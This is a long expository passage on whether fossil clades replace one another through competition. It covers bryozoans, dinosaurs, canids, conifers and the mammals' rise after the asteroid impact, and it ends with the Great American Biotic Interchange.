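Bryozoans are colonies of tiny filter-feeders, many of which spread as a crust over rocks and shells. When two colonies meet, one grows over the other, and the overgrown edge can fossilise, giving palaeontologists very rare direct evidence of which one won. Colonies of the cheilostome group routinely grow over those of the older cyclostome group. Cheilostomes were also once the minority and are now the majority, so if winning local contests ever leads one group to replace another globally, it should do so here.

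Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, compiled 40,190 fossil occurrences from the past 150 million years. Cheilostomes began to make up more than half the species in an average local assemblage between about 85 and 75 million years ago, and they overtook cyclostomes in the worldwide number of genera between about 77 and 69 million years ago. The team then tested whether changes in one time series helped predict later changes in another.

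Lidgard and colleagues expected a high origination rate in cheilostomes to depress origination in cyclostomes or raise their extinction rate. In both comparisons, the best-supported model had no relationship. Changes in the local share of species did not predict either clade's global rates. They found signs that the two clades' extinction rates influenced each other, with about four times as much support as for no relationship, but their estimates allow the influence to be zero or negative. The best estimates are positive, meaning that extinctions in one clade tended to accompany extinctions in the other, whereas under competition, extinctions in one clade should lower the other's extinction rate.

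The worldwide diversity of cyclostome genera also showed no sustained fall as cheilostomes diversified, although cyclostomes lost their majority. One reason may be that some cyclostomes reproduce or settle in ways that avoid encounters they would lose.

### Early dinosaurs

Textbooks used to credit the rise of the dinosaurs to better legs or a better metabolism. The dinosaurs' main rivals in the Late Triassic, from about 230 to 200 million years ago, were the crurotarsans, the branch of reptiles that includes crocodiles. Stephen Brusatte, Michael Benton and colleagues compared the two groups in *Superiority, Competition, and Opportunism in the Evolutionary Radiation of Dinosaurs* (2008). They scored both groups' skeletons for many features and measured how fast those features changed and how varied each group's body forms were.

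Dinosaurs and crurotarsans had evolved at indistinguishable rates, and crurotarsans had the wider range of forms. An observer in the Late Triassic would have had no obvious reason to expect dinosaurs to replace them. Most crurotarsan lineages then disappeared by the end of the Triassic, and dinosaurs spread into the ecological roles they had left.

This test measures the range of body forms rather than competitive strength, so it is less direct than tests that estimate extinction rates. But if dinosaurs had been clearly superior, some sign of it should have appeared within thirty million years.

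### Two cases in which competition fits

The dog family arose in North America about 40 million years ago and produced three subfamilies. Only one, the Caninae (wolves, foxes and their relatives), survives. In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*, Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues (2015) tested whether climate, body size or competition from other carnivores best explained the loss of the other two. They found that competition played a larger part than climate or body size. The extinct subfamilies declined because they produced fewer new species and lost existing ones, and both changes tracked the diversity of several competing clades.

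A team analysed more than 2,000 fossils and concluded that the arrival of cats from Asia had contributed to the extinction of as many as 40 dog species, according to HeritageDaily's *Competition from the ancestors of cats drove the extinction of many species* (2015). Cats reduced the survival of the ancient dogs, but dogs had no comparable effect on cats. In its release on the study, the University of Gothenburg inferred that the cats were more efficient predators. Tiago Quental, one of the researchers, told Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian science news service, that the Caninae were apparently unaffected. They lost species too, but new ones replaced them. The team assumes that the Caninae's ecology differed enough from that of cats for them to escape the competition.

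This is among the better-supported cases of competitive replacement between clades, and the outcome fits the theory of niche overlap, since the dogs least like cats survived. The evidence that some carnivores displaced the older dogs is stronger than the evidence that cats did. In their later paper on the method, Silvestro, Pires and colleagues acknowledge that when a younger clade displaces an older one, the test often cannot identify which of several competitors was responsible, a difficulty they also note in earlier analyses.

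The other positive result comes from conifers. Flowering plants spread rapidly between about 125 and 80 million years ago, and conifers became far less diverse. In *The rise of angiosperms pushed conifers to decline during global cooling*, Condamine, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) compared competition and climate change as explanations for the decline, using both fossils and family trees built from the DNA of living conifers. The diversity of flowering plants best explained the conifers' extinction rate. The agreement between fossils and DNA strengthens this result, because gaps in the fossil record cannot easily produce the same error in both.

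According to Botany One's *Flowering plants spelled the end of gymnosperm dominance*, the conifer extinction rate rose between 110 and 100 million years ago and stayed high. It exceeded the rate at which new species appeared only during the Cenozoic, which began 66 million years ago, so the net loss of species started more than thirty million years after extinctions increased. Conifers had been slow to produce new species even before flowering plants appeared, and a later cooling of the climate added to their extinctions. Condamine and colleagues conclude that flowering plants pushed conifers out of the warm tropics. Conifers still form the great forests of the far north, so in this case competitive replacement meant a smaller range and fewer species.

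### A replacement with a known cause

Nobody can check whether a conclusion that one fossil group drove out another is correct, so Strotz and Lieberman (2023), in *The end of the line*, studied a replacement that everyone agrees was competitive, that of the steam locomotive. They argue that confidently attributing an extinction to competition requires a measurable trait that matters to survival, identified competitors that overlap with the group that died out, a nearly complete record from origin to extinction, and good reason to dismiss other causes. Fossil clades almost never meet all four conditions, but steam locomotives come close. Coal never ran short, rail freight kept growing, and engineers still know how to build the machines, which helps rule out other causes.

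They chose tractive effort, the force with which a locomotive can pull, as the trait to study, and took the data from about 16,000 designs built between 1829 and 1964. The average drifted upwards until 1881, a pattern best described by a random walk, and then rose steadily until 1945. The most powerful designs peaked around the First World War, when couplings were already breaking under the strain and the largest engines no longer fitted through tunnels. From 1921 the weakest designs grew stronger too, because cars and lorries had begun to take the light work. After 1945 diesel took over and the average fell.

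Strotz and Lieberman propose looking for this sequence in fossils. When a competitor arrives, the incumbent's traits start to move in one direction, then reach a physical limit. Finally, the bottom of the range moves as well, which means that no part of the incumbent's niche is still safe. A rising average doesn't show that a group is secure, because the incumbents were improving for most of the time they were losing. A crisis can also hide the trend, as when an oil shortage during the Second World War briefly pushed steam production back up.

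The match at the start of the sequence is somewhat suspect, because the first electric tramway in a large city opened in Berlin only in 1881, and one tramway cannot have changed locomotive design across Europe and North America in the same year. Strotz and Lieberman point to the electrification of suburban lines and to growing demand for fast intercity trains, but that demand would have required stronger engines even without a competitor. Engineers can also anticipate a rival and redesign within months, whereas natural selection acts only once competition affects which organisms survive and breed.

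The borophagines, one of the two extinct subfamilies of dogs, did show a similar pattern. Their body size began to shift when the first direct competitor appeared, and shifted further as more competitors arrived. This is a different kind of evidence that gives the canid result some support, although the data come from the same study.

They also suggest, based on the locomotives, that competition may destroy a clade only when its niche overlaps almost completely with the newcomer's and it cannot move to another way of living. One case can't establish this, because diesel and electric engines not only overlapped almost completely with steam but were also much better, so a smaller overlap might have been enough.

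### What global counts can miss

Defenders of competition object that most of these tests are done at the wrong scale, because they compare worldwide totals of genera, while animals compete in a particular bay or valley. There is plenty of competition at the local scale. Guo and colleagues describe cage experiments in which mussels raised the death rate of brachiopods, especially when predators were absent. *Macroecological Evidence for Competitive Regional-Scale Interactions between the Two Major Clades* reports that, among living carnivores, killing by other carnivore species accounts for up to 68% of deaths in some species.

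Local losses do not always add up to the decline of a whole clade. An incumbent may lose to a newcomer in calm water but persist where storms or predators keep both populations low. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, warns that the effect of an interaction on a clade's diversity "cannot be readily extrapolated" from its effect on individual organisms. Guo and colleagues agree that bivalves may have excluded brachiopods in some places, but argue that intense and widespread competition would have altered the clades' rates. Their argument is fair when the question is whether newcomers ruin incumbents, because a clade that loses many local contests but keeps its genera has survived.

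The objection is stronger where losing means losing dominance, because genus counts do not measure how many individuals there were or how much ground they covered. *The stepwise rise of angiosperm-dominated terrestrial ecosystems* (2025) describes a Colombian forest from the last few million years of the Cretaceous in which flowering plants had the greatest variety of forms while conifers and their relatives still dominated the canopy. A clade could also keep its genera while losing most of its territory. Lidgard and colleagues accept that the share of species in an assemblage is only a proxy for abundance, and that they had too few records of overgrowth to test its effect directly.

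Liow and Quental (2025), in *Biotic interactions and their consequences for macroevolution*, note that large-scale studies often do not verify that the species lived in the same places or used the same resources, and recommend adding that information to the models. Graciotti, Quental and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*, did so for competition among the dogs themselves, combining the animals' overlap in time, geography, size and teeth. They found that crowding slowed the formation of new species early on, while the family was expanding, but did not raise the extinction rate. This suggests that competition may more often prevent new species from forming than kill off existing ones. It does not contradict the effect of cats on dogs, which is a different interaction.

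### How common competitive replacement appears to be

Competitive replacement of one large clade by another seems to be real but uncommon. In Benton and Storrs's survey, at most about one in twenty new tetrapod families was a candidate. Among the famous proposed cases, those involving dogs and conifers have held up under modern tests, but those involving brachiopods, cyclostome bryozoans and the rivals of the early dinosaurs have not. The case involving sparassodonts, South America's extinct marsupial-like predators, has not held up either. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* (2022) found no evidence that they competed with other predators.

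We can't use those six cases to estimate how often one group drives out another. Researchers chose them because competition already looked plausible, so they should include more real examples than a random sample would. The studies also aren't fully independent. Benton worked on the tetrapod survey, the dinosaur study and the brachiopod study, which all came out against competition, and Daniele Silvestro worked on both studies that came out for it. However, the brachiopod team used Silvestro's software and got a negative answer, so the program does not find competition everywhere.

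Given the error rates from the simulations, the reliability of a positive result also depends on how common competition was, which is the quantity in dispute. Suppose that 5% of a thousand possible interactions, in datasets of twenty clades, are truly competitive. The test would find about 24 of the 50 real effects and produce roughly 62 false positives, so only 28% of its positive results would be correct. If 30% of the interactions were competitive, about 76% of the positive results would be correct. The conifer and dog results are more credible than this calculation implies, because each has support from a second kind of evidence.

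The true share of competitive replacements could easily be several times higher or lower than 5%. The estimate also applies mainly to slow replacements, in which the two clades overlapped for millions of years. A newcomer that eliminated an incumbent within a few thousand years would leave almost no overlap for these methods to analyse, and palaeontologists could easily attribute the loss to another cause.

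## Incumbency and the rise of mammals after the dinosaurs

Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 100 million years, but became the dominant large land animals only after an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago. Palaeontologists usually explain this delay by incumbency advantage. The dinosaurs already held the niches for large animals, and holding a niche can be enough to keep out even a better-suited rival.

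### Why a better newcomer can fail

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, an incumbent can keep out a fitter newcomer only if their niche overlap is above 1, meaning that on balance each species harms the other more than it harms itself. This can happen when two species eat the same food and also fight each other or eat each other's young. Suppose the overlap is 1.5 and the newcomer is 1.2 times as fit. The incumbent's effect on the newcomer is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, which is above 1, so a few newcomers among many incumbents will dwindle. The newcomer's effect on the incumbent is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, so a few incumbents among many newcomers would dwindle too, and whichever species came first stays.

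When the overlap is ρ, this protection works only against newcomers less than ρ times as fit as the incumbent. In this example, a newcomer twice as fit would get in and then eliminate the incumbent. A newcomer below this limit can increase only after something else cuts the incumbent to below 80% of its usual numbers (1 ÷ 1.25), and it must become common before the incumbent recovers.

Real incumbents have also had many generations to adapt to local conditions, while a new species usually starts with few individuals, which may struggle to find mates. Ezard and Purvis (2016), in *Environmental changes define ecological limits to species richness*, connect incumbency with contest competition, in which the winners get all the resources they need and the losers go without. The alternative is scramble competition, in which everyone shares equally until nobody has enough. They fitted models of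 both kinds of competition to the history of 210 species of planktonic foraminifera, single-celled sea organisms with an exceptionally complete fossil record.

When Ezard and Purvis allowed for changes in temperature and seafloor sediments, models with an upper limit on the number of plankton species had 75% of the statistical support, and models without competition had 3%. Over the shortest time steps, contest competition had about six times as much support as scramble competition. These results suggest that plankton species hold their niches against new ones, and that environmental change alters the number of niches. But the percentages only rank the models tested, and the evidence is indirect because it comes from species counts rather than observations of newcomers failing.

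### Replacement one vacancy at a time

Incumbent species die out for many reasons, and as Jablonski points out, this keeps making room for new species even in quiet times. Rosenzweig and McCord's *Incumbent replacement* (1991) bases a theory of replacement on these vacancies. Replacement begins when a clade evolves a trait that improves one function with less loss of function elsewhere. This clade need not drive any incumbent species extinct, but when one disappears, the newer clade is more likely to produce its replacement.

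The pace of replacement then depends on how often incumbents die out. Suppose each incumbent species has a 5% chance of dying out every million years, and the newer clade fills every vacancy. Half the incumbents will be gone after about 14 million years and three-quarters after about 28 million. A mass extinction that removed three-quarters of them would open as many places at once. This could explain why replacements often cluster around mass extinctions even when the newer clade has an advantage.

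Rosenzweig and McCord use turtles as their example. Early turtles had straight necks, while later ones could bend their necks to protect their heads inside their shells. The southern newcomers folded their necks sideways, and the northern ones bent them into an S. Neck-bending turtles replaced straight-necked ones four or five times in different parts of the world, as early as the Cretaceous in Eurasia and as late as the Pleistocene, the period of the recent ice ages, in mainland Australia. Each replacement took millions of years, and much of the one in North America happened in a burst during and just after a mass extinction.

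If neither kind of turtle had an advantage, the chance of neck-benders winning all five replacements would be 1 in 32, or 1 in 16 if there were only four. So the newer turtles were probably better in some way, although the comparison can't show that the neck was the reason. Direct competition can also take millions of years, so the slow pace doesn't rule it out, but the burst around a mass extinction fits Rosenzweig and McCord's explanation better.

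Incumbent replacement falls between competitive and opportunistic replacement. Something other than the newcomer eliminates each incumbent species, but the newcomer's superiority stops the incumbent clade from regaining the niches it lost. This lowers the incumbent clade's origination rate without raising its extinction rate, so a search for newcomers that kill off established species would miss it.

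### Mammals in the time of the dinosaurs

*Patterns of mammalian jaw ecomorphological disparity during the Mesozoic/Cenozoic transition* (2019) describes how two decades of discoveries changed palaeontologists' view of the mammals of the Mesozoic era, which ended with the asteroid impact. Palaeontologists had pictured them as small animals with unspecialised ways of life, but some swam, dug burrows, climbed trees or glided between them, and the badger-sized *Repenomamus* ate meat. Most still weighed less than a kilogram, and the heaviest reached about 14 kg (Brocklehurst, Panciroli and colleagues, 2021, *Mammaliaform extinctions as a driver of the morphological radiation of Cenozoic mammals*).

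Mammals had also diversified repeatedly before the impact. *The decline and fall of the mammalian stem* (2024) lists bursts of diversification in the Jurassic, in the mid-Cretaceous as flowering plants spread, and in the Late Cretaceous. Dinosaurs therefore did not stop mammals from producing new species and ways of life. If dinosaurs held mammals back, they did so by limiting how large mammals grew.

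Researchers disagree about how far the rise of placental mammals, the group that includes humans, whales and mice, had progressed by the time of the impact. Halliday, Upchurch and Goswami (2016), in *Eutherians experienced elevated evolutionary rates in the immediate aftermath*, combined fossils with a family tree and estimated that placentals probably arose before the impact, but that fewer than ten of their lineages survived it. Most branching within modern orders, such as rodents and carnivores, came soon afterwards. In the first five million years after the impact, placentals and their close relatives evolved new body features about three times as fast as before.

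Upham, Esselstyn and Jetz (2021), in *Molecules and fossils tell distinct yet complementary stories of mammal diversification*, found a burst of mammal turnover in fossils from the Paleocene, the first ten million years after the impact, but not in a family tree of living species. Such a tree contains little information about groups with no living descendants, and several of the most successful Paleocene groups later died out. The fossils are therefore probably the better guide to what happened just after the impact.

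### The impact and the first million years

The impact probably killed through some combination of wildfires, acid rain and global cooling. More than three-quarters of species disappeared, including every dinosaur except some of the birds. Mammals, the newcomers in this case, also lost their largest species.

Rocks that record what happened next on land are rare, and most hold only fragments of animals. In 2019 Tyler Lyson and colleagues described an exception, an outcrop of about 27 square kilometres at Corral Bluffs in Colorado. It spans the last 100,000 years of the Cretaceous and roughly the first million years afterwards. The team found fossil vertebrates at 299 sites and dated the layers with volcanic ash and the record of reversals in the Earth's magnetic field. The paper, which Science in the Classroom's *Did the dinosaur extinction lead to the evolution of larger mammals?* reproduces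 with notes, gives this sequence:

| Time | Largest known mammals | Changes at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the impact | About 8 kg | The climate cools |
| Within 100,000 years after it | About 6 kg | Mammal species in the region rise from 9 to 21 |
| About 300,000 years after | More than 20 kg | Plant-eating specialists appear and plant diversity levels off at a high value |
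| About 700,000 years after | 34 kg and 47 kg | The bean family appears |

The first two weights come from other sites, the 8 kg animal from North Dakota and the 6 kg one from elsewhere in the same Colorado basin. The search also favoured large animals, so Lyson and colleagues tracked the largest mammals instead of the average. Even with those limits, the contrast is large. No known mammal had exceeded about 14 kg in more than 100 million years with dinosaurs, but within 700,000 years of the dinosaurs' disappearance one weighed more than three times as much.

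In 2010 Felisa Smith and colleagues compiled the maximum size of land mammals on each continent and found that it rose nearly exponentially after the impact, then levelled off about 40 million years ago. The largest species eventually weighed around 17 tonnes. The timing and the upper limit were similar on continents with different climates and different mammals, as we would expect if mammals everywhere were filling the same kind of vacancy.

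Lyson and colleagues point out that mammals' increases in size at Corral Bluffs coincided with warmer periods and with new plants, which could have provided richer food. These changes may well have determined how quickly mammals recovered. They are a less convincing explanation for why mammals had stayed small before, because the time of the dinosaurs also had warm periods and new plants.

### Other mammals as incumbents

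Mammals could diversify in more than size, and Brocklehurst and colleagues found signs that the ancestors of today's mammals faced another incumbent. They studied therians, the group that contains placentals and marsupials. For each pair of species, they compared the estimated number of evolutionary changes separating the two with how different their skeletons were. With more changes, skeletons keep growing more different unless the group is constrained, in which case the differences level off as the same forms evolve again and again.

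For Mesozoic therians, the differences levelled off at 0.64 on the team's scale, below the 0.69 to 0.80 that simulations predicted. Older mammal lineages had higher levels and kept producing new forms. The lineage that includes placentals was at 0.72 before the impact and 0.74 for more than four million years after it, so it stayed almost as constrained. It reached 0.85 only in the later Paleocene. Placentals and their relatives therefore evolved quickly at first without producing especially new skeletons.

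The delay is hard to explain if dinosaurs were the only obstacle. It is also hard to explain why even members of the placental lineage weighing under 100 g were released from constraint, since the smallest dinosaurs weighed about 400 g and ecosystem models suggest that they had little effect on such small mammals. Brocklehurst and colleagues propose that older groups of mammals had occupied many of the niches for small animals. One candidate is the multituberculates, the rodent-like group in Benton and Storrs's survey. They survived the impact, reached their greatest variety of forms soon afterwards, and declined around the time the placental lineage began to produce new forms.

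Events on the southern continents also fit this account. Other old mammal groups dominated there in the Late Cretaceous but lost much of their diversity around the time of the impact. Placentals and marsupials then spread there.

The evidence that multituberculates held placentals back is still mainly about timing. The estimated changes in how freely multituberculates could evolve were within the range that chance could produce. The climate was also warming in the later Paleocene, and more productive forests were spreading. Both could have harmed multituberculates and helped placentals without any competition between the two groups. Brocklehurst and colleagues accept this possibility, and they do not deny that dinosaurs limited the size of mammals.

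A disaster may not always end incumbency. The asteroid removed the incumbents in the niches for large animals, but some older mammal groups survived in the niches for small animals and may have held newcomers back for another four million years.

### Bodies grew before brains

Mammals now have the largest brains of any vertebrates relative to body size, but researchers have disagreed about whether those brains evolved early enough to explain mammals' takeover. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Harry Jerison argued that mammals' bodies grew first, and that their brains grew only in proportion until much later. A 2021 study concluded instead that relative brain size rose after the impact, but it did not directly include any Paleocene fossils.

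In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022) tested the two ideas with skulls from the period. They CT-scanned 34 mammals, half from the Paleocene and half from the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago), and added earlier data. Because bigger animals tend to have bigger brains, they compared each brain with the size expected for an animal of that weight and ancestry.

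Mammals' brains grew in the Paleocene, but their bodies grew faster, so relative brain size fell. This happened independently in several groups. The parts of the brain that process smell and help control eye movements kept about the same proportions as in the Mesozoic. The pattern held under different estimates of body weight and different dates for the origin of placentals.

The fall in relative brain size surprised Bertrand and colleagues, because living mammals with relatively large brains are better at solving problems and coping with unfamiliar surroundings, abilities that should have been useful after a mass extinction. But according to the University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022), maintaining a large brain would probably have harmed early placentals in the upheaval after the impact unless they needed it to find food.

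This weakens the second species argument's reason for singling out intelligence. Mammals had already had bursts of relative brain growth in the Mesozoic, yet they stayed small while the dinosaurs lived, and when they took over the vacant niches their brains were shrinking relative to their bodies. Early placentals may have been more intelligent than their brain size suggests, because skulls show little about how a brain was wired. Even so, they evidently did not need relatively larger brains to replace the dinosaurs.

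Later fossils give more support to the idea that intelligence was an advantage. In the Eocene, relative brain size increased independently in early primates, rodents, carnivores, whales and the relatives of horses. Much of the growth was in the neocortex, which combines information from the senses and supports higher cognition. The older placental groups, which had smaller brains relative to their bodies, eventually died out. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that larger brains became worthwhile once niches had filled and competition had increased.

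That would make the Eocene a closer match than the fall of the dinosaurs for the second species argument, because cleverer newcomers would have replaced less clever incumbents. But the groups with larger brains differed from the older ones in other ways, including their senses and often their diets. The study did not test whether larger brains caused the replacement.

### Whether dinosaurs were already in decline

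The dinosaurs' hold on their niches would look less impressive if they were already dying out when the asteroid struck. In 2016 Manabu Sakamoto and colleagues argued that for tens of millions of years before the impact, dinosaur species had been disappearing faster than new ones arose. Joe Bonsor reran the analysis with newer and more varied data and concluded in 2020 that many groups were doing well until the end, as the Natural History Museum's *Dinosaurs were not in decline before the asteroid wiped them out* reports. According to Cosmos, a 2022 study of Chinese dinosaur eggs instead suggested a decline over the last two million years of the Cretaceous.

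Two studies in 2025 strengthened the case against a decline. Chris Dean of University College London and colleagues analysed more than 8,000 North American fossils from the last 18 million years of the Cretaceous. In the raw record, the number of dinosaur species peaks about 75 million years ago and then falls. The team thinks this fall probably reflects faulty fossil data, according to Live Science's *Dinosaurs might still roam Earth if it weren't for the asteroid*. In a statement quoted in Discover's *New Evidence Debunks the Theory That Dinosaurs Were Declining Before the Asteroid*, Dean said that dinosaurs in the region "may have been doing better than previously suggested".

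The other study, by Andrew Flynn and colleagues, examined dinosaurs in New Mexico whose age had been uncertain. The team dated the rocks containing them to the last 380,000 years of the Cretaceous, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research uncovers last surviving dinosaurs in New Mexico*. They therefore lived at the same time as the better-known dinosaurs of Montana and North Dakota, but they formed a distinct community. Sakamoto, who was not involved in the study, called the new date "a significant and important contribution" in National Geographic's *New evidence reveals dinosaurs were thriving right up to the moment*.

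Both studies cover North America, and even there the evidence is limited. Paul Barrett of the Natural History Museum told Science News that most of what we know about the dinosaurs' last few thousand years comes from a relatively small part of the continent (*Dinosaurs were thriving before the asteroid hit, new analysis suggests*). *Dinosaur science* (2025), an overview of the field, lists Africa and India among the places where palaeontologists have looked too little.

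Dinosaurs could also have been numerous but fragile. *Tetrapod species–area relationships across the Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction* (2025) cites models in which North American dinosaur communities late in the Cretaceous were more vulnerable to a failure of plant growth than earlier ones were. It also cites evidence that these communities had become more alike from place to place, although the New Mexico dates are now evidence against this. A fragile incumbent can keep its niches as long as nothing disturbs it. On balance, a long worldwide decline now looks unlikely, and even if one occurred, it would support competitive replacement only if mammals had helped cause it.

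### If the asteroid had missed

The history of mammals is good evidence that an incumbent can hold off a capable rival for more than 100 million years, until an outside shock removes it. We can't tell from this one case whether the dinosaurs would have kept their place without the impact. Mammals might eventually have taken the niches for large animals one vacancy at a time, as neck-bending turtles replaced straight-necked ones. Jablonski mentions a model of sea life in which the end-Permian extinction sped up the rise of the modern fauna but was not necessary for it.

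No comparable slow takeover is visible among large land animals. Large dinosaur species must have died out many times during those 100 million years, and other dinosaurs took their places. If mammals had any advantage in competing for these vacancies, it was too small to show, and they may have had none. Their success after the impact shows that they could live as large animals once the niches were empty, but not that they were better at it than dinosaurs.

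The mammals' advantage may have been in surviving the disaster, where small bodies and flexible diets probably helped. The second species argument concerns a different ability, the ability to beat a healthy incumbent.

Measured by number of living species, dinosaurs are still ahead of placental mammals. Birds are a branch of the dinosaur clade and have about 11,000 living species, compared with a little over 6,000 for placental mammals.

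## The Great American Biotic Interchange

After the dinosaurs disappeared, mammals spread into the vacant niches on every continent, and South America's mammals did so mostly in isolation. About three million years ago the Isthmus of Panama joined South America to North America, and animals crossed it in both directions in what is called the Great American Biotic Interchange. Each continent had its own incumbents and sent newcomers to the other, so we can compare how each continent's animals fared in both roles. For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of the result was that northern mammals were better competitors.

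### Two faunas and a land bridge

South America had little contact with other continents for more than 50 million years, according to *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* (2020). Its mammals included ground sloths, armadillos and their giant armoured relatives, the glyptodonts, as well as litopterns and notoungulates, two extinct groups of hoofed plant-eaters. The main mammalian predators were the sparassodonts, close relatives of marsupials. North America had dogs, cats, bears, horses, camels and deer, and had exchanged animals with Asia many times.

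Researchers disagree about when the land bridge formed. The traditional date is about three million years ago. In 2015 Camilo Montes and colleagues argued that the seaway between the continents had closed by 13 to 15 million years ago, while Christine Bacon and colleagues dated the isthmus to between six and ten million years ago. If either earlier date is right, most land animals did not cross until millions of years after the bridge formed, and something other than water must have held them back.

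Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, argue that climate was the cause. From 87 publications, they collected 325 records of animals and plants moving between the continents, 245 of them mammals. The movements were sporadic from 23 million years ago, continuous from about 15 million years ago, and became much more frequent over the last five million years as the world cooled.

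The correlation is hard to interpret because younger rocks usually hold more fossils, so the number of records would probably have risen towards the present even in a stable climate. When a publication named only a geological period, the team entered the period's start and end as two separate dates. Their earliest records date from 23.03 million years ago, exactly when the Miocene began, so this rule may have produced some of the oldest crossings.

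The first mammals crossed well before the traditional date. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, a paper on South American rodents, ground sloths reached North America about nine million years ago, and a relative of the raccoon reached South America about 7.3 million years ago. The main waves began about 2.7 million years ago and came in pulses as ice ages lowered the sea and changed the vegetation.

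### How uneven the exchange was

About 45% of South America's living mammal genera descend from northern newcomers, as Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) report in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*. Only 10% of North America's genera descend from southern ones, but that figure excludes Central America. Including it raises the southern share to 37%.

So the famous contrast compares all of South America, including the tropics, with the mostly cooler part of North America. In Panama, southern lineages make up 57% of mammals today, up from 5% of the fossil mammals from the early Miocene, about 20 million years ago. Using DNA from living animals, Christine Bacon's team found that from about six million years ago, movement was 30% faster from south to north than from north to south. Carrillo and colleagues think the DNA and fossil evidence differ because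 DNA mainly reflects the tropics, while most of the fossils come from temperate regions. Southern animals may therefore have done well in warm forests, while northern ones did well in cooler, more open country.

### Simpson's explanation and its rivals

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, whose *Splendid Isolation* (1980) is the classic history of South American mammals, attributed the asymmetry to the northern mammals' greater experience of competition. Repeated exchanges with Asia had exposed them to successive rivals, and those that survived were hard to beat. South America's mammals had faced fewer rivals. In his account, superior newcomers displaced the incumbents, as in the second species argument, but their advantage was not intelligence.

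But South America had not been completely sheltered. *The latitudinal diversity gradient in South American mammals revisited* (2017) dates the first relatives of guinea pigs there to about 41 million years ago, with monkeys arriving later. Both groups settled alongside the older residents. Some of these residents, the marsupials and native hoofed mammals, had ancestors that came from North America about 65 million years ago, according to *Historical biogeography of the Isthmus of Panama*.

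Other explanations do not depend on northern mammals being superior. During ice ages the tropics became drier, and grassland may have spread through Central America, opening a corridor for open-country animals. Temperate North America was about six times as large as temperate South America, so many more of these animals would have lived north of the corridor than south of it. Northern mammals could also have crossed at a higher rate, or produced new genera faster once they arrived, which was the prevailing view before 2020. The southern incumbents could also have been dying out faster, whatever the cause.

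### Testing four mechanisms

Carrillo and colleagues tested four mechanisms that could have acted together: (1) more frequent dispersal from north to south, (2) faster origination among northern newcomers, (3) higher extinction among southern incumbents, and (4) equal rates of dispersal from pools of unequal size. Under the fourth, if a tenth of each continent's genera cross, twice as many come from the continent with twice as many genera.

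They used 19,878 fossil occurrences, 16,859 from North America and 3,019 from South America. They classified each genus as northern or southern by where the oldest fossils of its order, or in some cases its family, came from. They estimated origination and extinction rates with PyRate, the birth–death program described earlier, and dispersal with a related model that allowed for the thinner southern record. In the Pleistocene, a typical northern genus left 3.75 times as many known fossils per million years as a southern one. They repeated the analysis 100 times with different plausible dates for the fossils, and left out the last 126,000 years because the extinctions around the time humans arrived would have distorted the rates.

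Dispersal was about equal in both directions. In the Pleistocene, the estimated rates were 0.65 per genus per million years southward and 0.60 northward, a difference well within the uncertainty. Extinction rates among the incumbents did differ, and the table gives the best estimates, per genus per million years, for the Pliocene (5.3 to 2.6 million years ago) and the part of the Pleistocene the team analysed.

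| Group | Pliocene origination | Pliocene extinction | Pleistocene origination | Pleistocene extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern incumbents in South America | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Northern incumbents in North America | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Northern newcomers in South America | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Southern newcomers in North America | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

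The number of southern incumbent genera fell by 52% between the late Miocene and the Pliocene, compared with 25% for northern incumbents. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that the higher extinction of southern mammals drove the asymmetry, partly by leaving fewer southern genera to move north when the main exchange began.

The fourth mechanism shows up clearly in their counts for the early and middle Pleistocene. Northern orders with at least five genera at home had 194 genera in North America and 62 newcomer genera in South America. The equivalent southern orders had 65 genera in South America and 19 newcomer genera in North America. For every hundred genera at home, there were about 32 northern newcomers abroad and 29 southern ones, so the two sides did about equally well relative to the pools they came from. These simple counts do not correct for the sparser southern fossil record, but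 they make the northern success look much less remarkable than the totals do.

The evidence against faster origination among the northern newcomers is weaker. Their estimated origination rate in the Pliocene was about twice that of the southern newcomers. Carrillo and colleagues found no significant difference because there were so few newcomers that the plausible ranges were wide, 0.23 to 1.12 for the northern ones and 0 to 0.72 for the southern ones. Fossils may also underrepresent the sigmodontines, a group of rodents with northern ancestors. They now have more than 500 described species and are the largest mammal clade that took part in the interchange, according to *Phylogenomics of sigmodontine rodents* (2025). DNA evidence suggests that they diversified in South America before the Pleistocene, and rodents of northern origin are now most diverse in the Andes, which have few well-sampled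 fossil sites. So origination probably contributed more to the present 45% than the fossil rates suggest.

### When the southern incumbents died out

Carrillo said in an interview that the study "shifts the narrative" that South American mammals were less competitive, which he called oversimplified (Azar, in *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*). But high extinction among the incumbents does not by itself contradict Simpson, because we would also expect it if superior newcomers were driving them out.

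The timing better supports Carrillo's case. The southern incumbents' extinction rate was highest in the Pliocene, when few northern genera had arrived. In the Pleistocene, the number of northern genera in South America quadrupled, yet the southern incumbents' extinction rate fell to about that of incumbents in North America. If northern mammals had generally been driving out southern ones, the rate should have risen as northern mammals became common. A few early arrivals may already have eliminated the most vulnerable genera, but that is a narrower claim than Simpson's.

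About 3.3 million years ago, 37% of the mammal genera and 53% of the species in the Pampas, the plains of Argentina, disappeared. These losses appear just above a layer that records a meteorite impact, and the climate there was becoming cooler and drier. Most of the Pliocene fossils come from the same region, so a regional disaster could account for much of what looks like a continental one. Carrillo, Forasiepi and colleagues (2015) found in *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange* that tropical and temperate South America had distinct mammal communities before and during the first arrivals, so the Pampas may not be typical.

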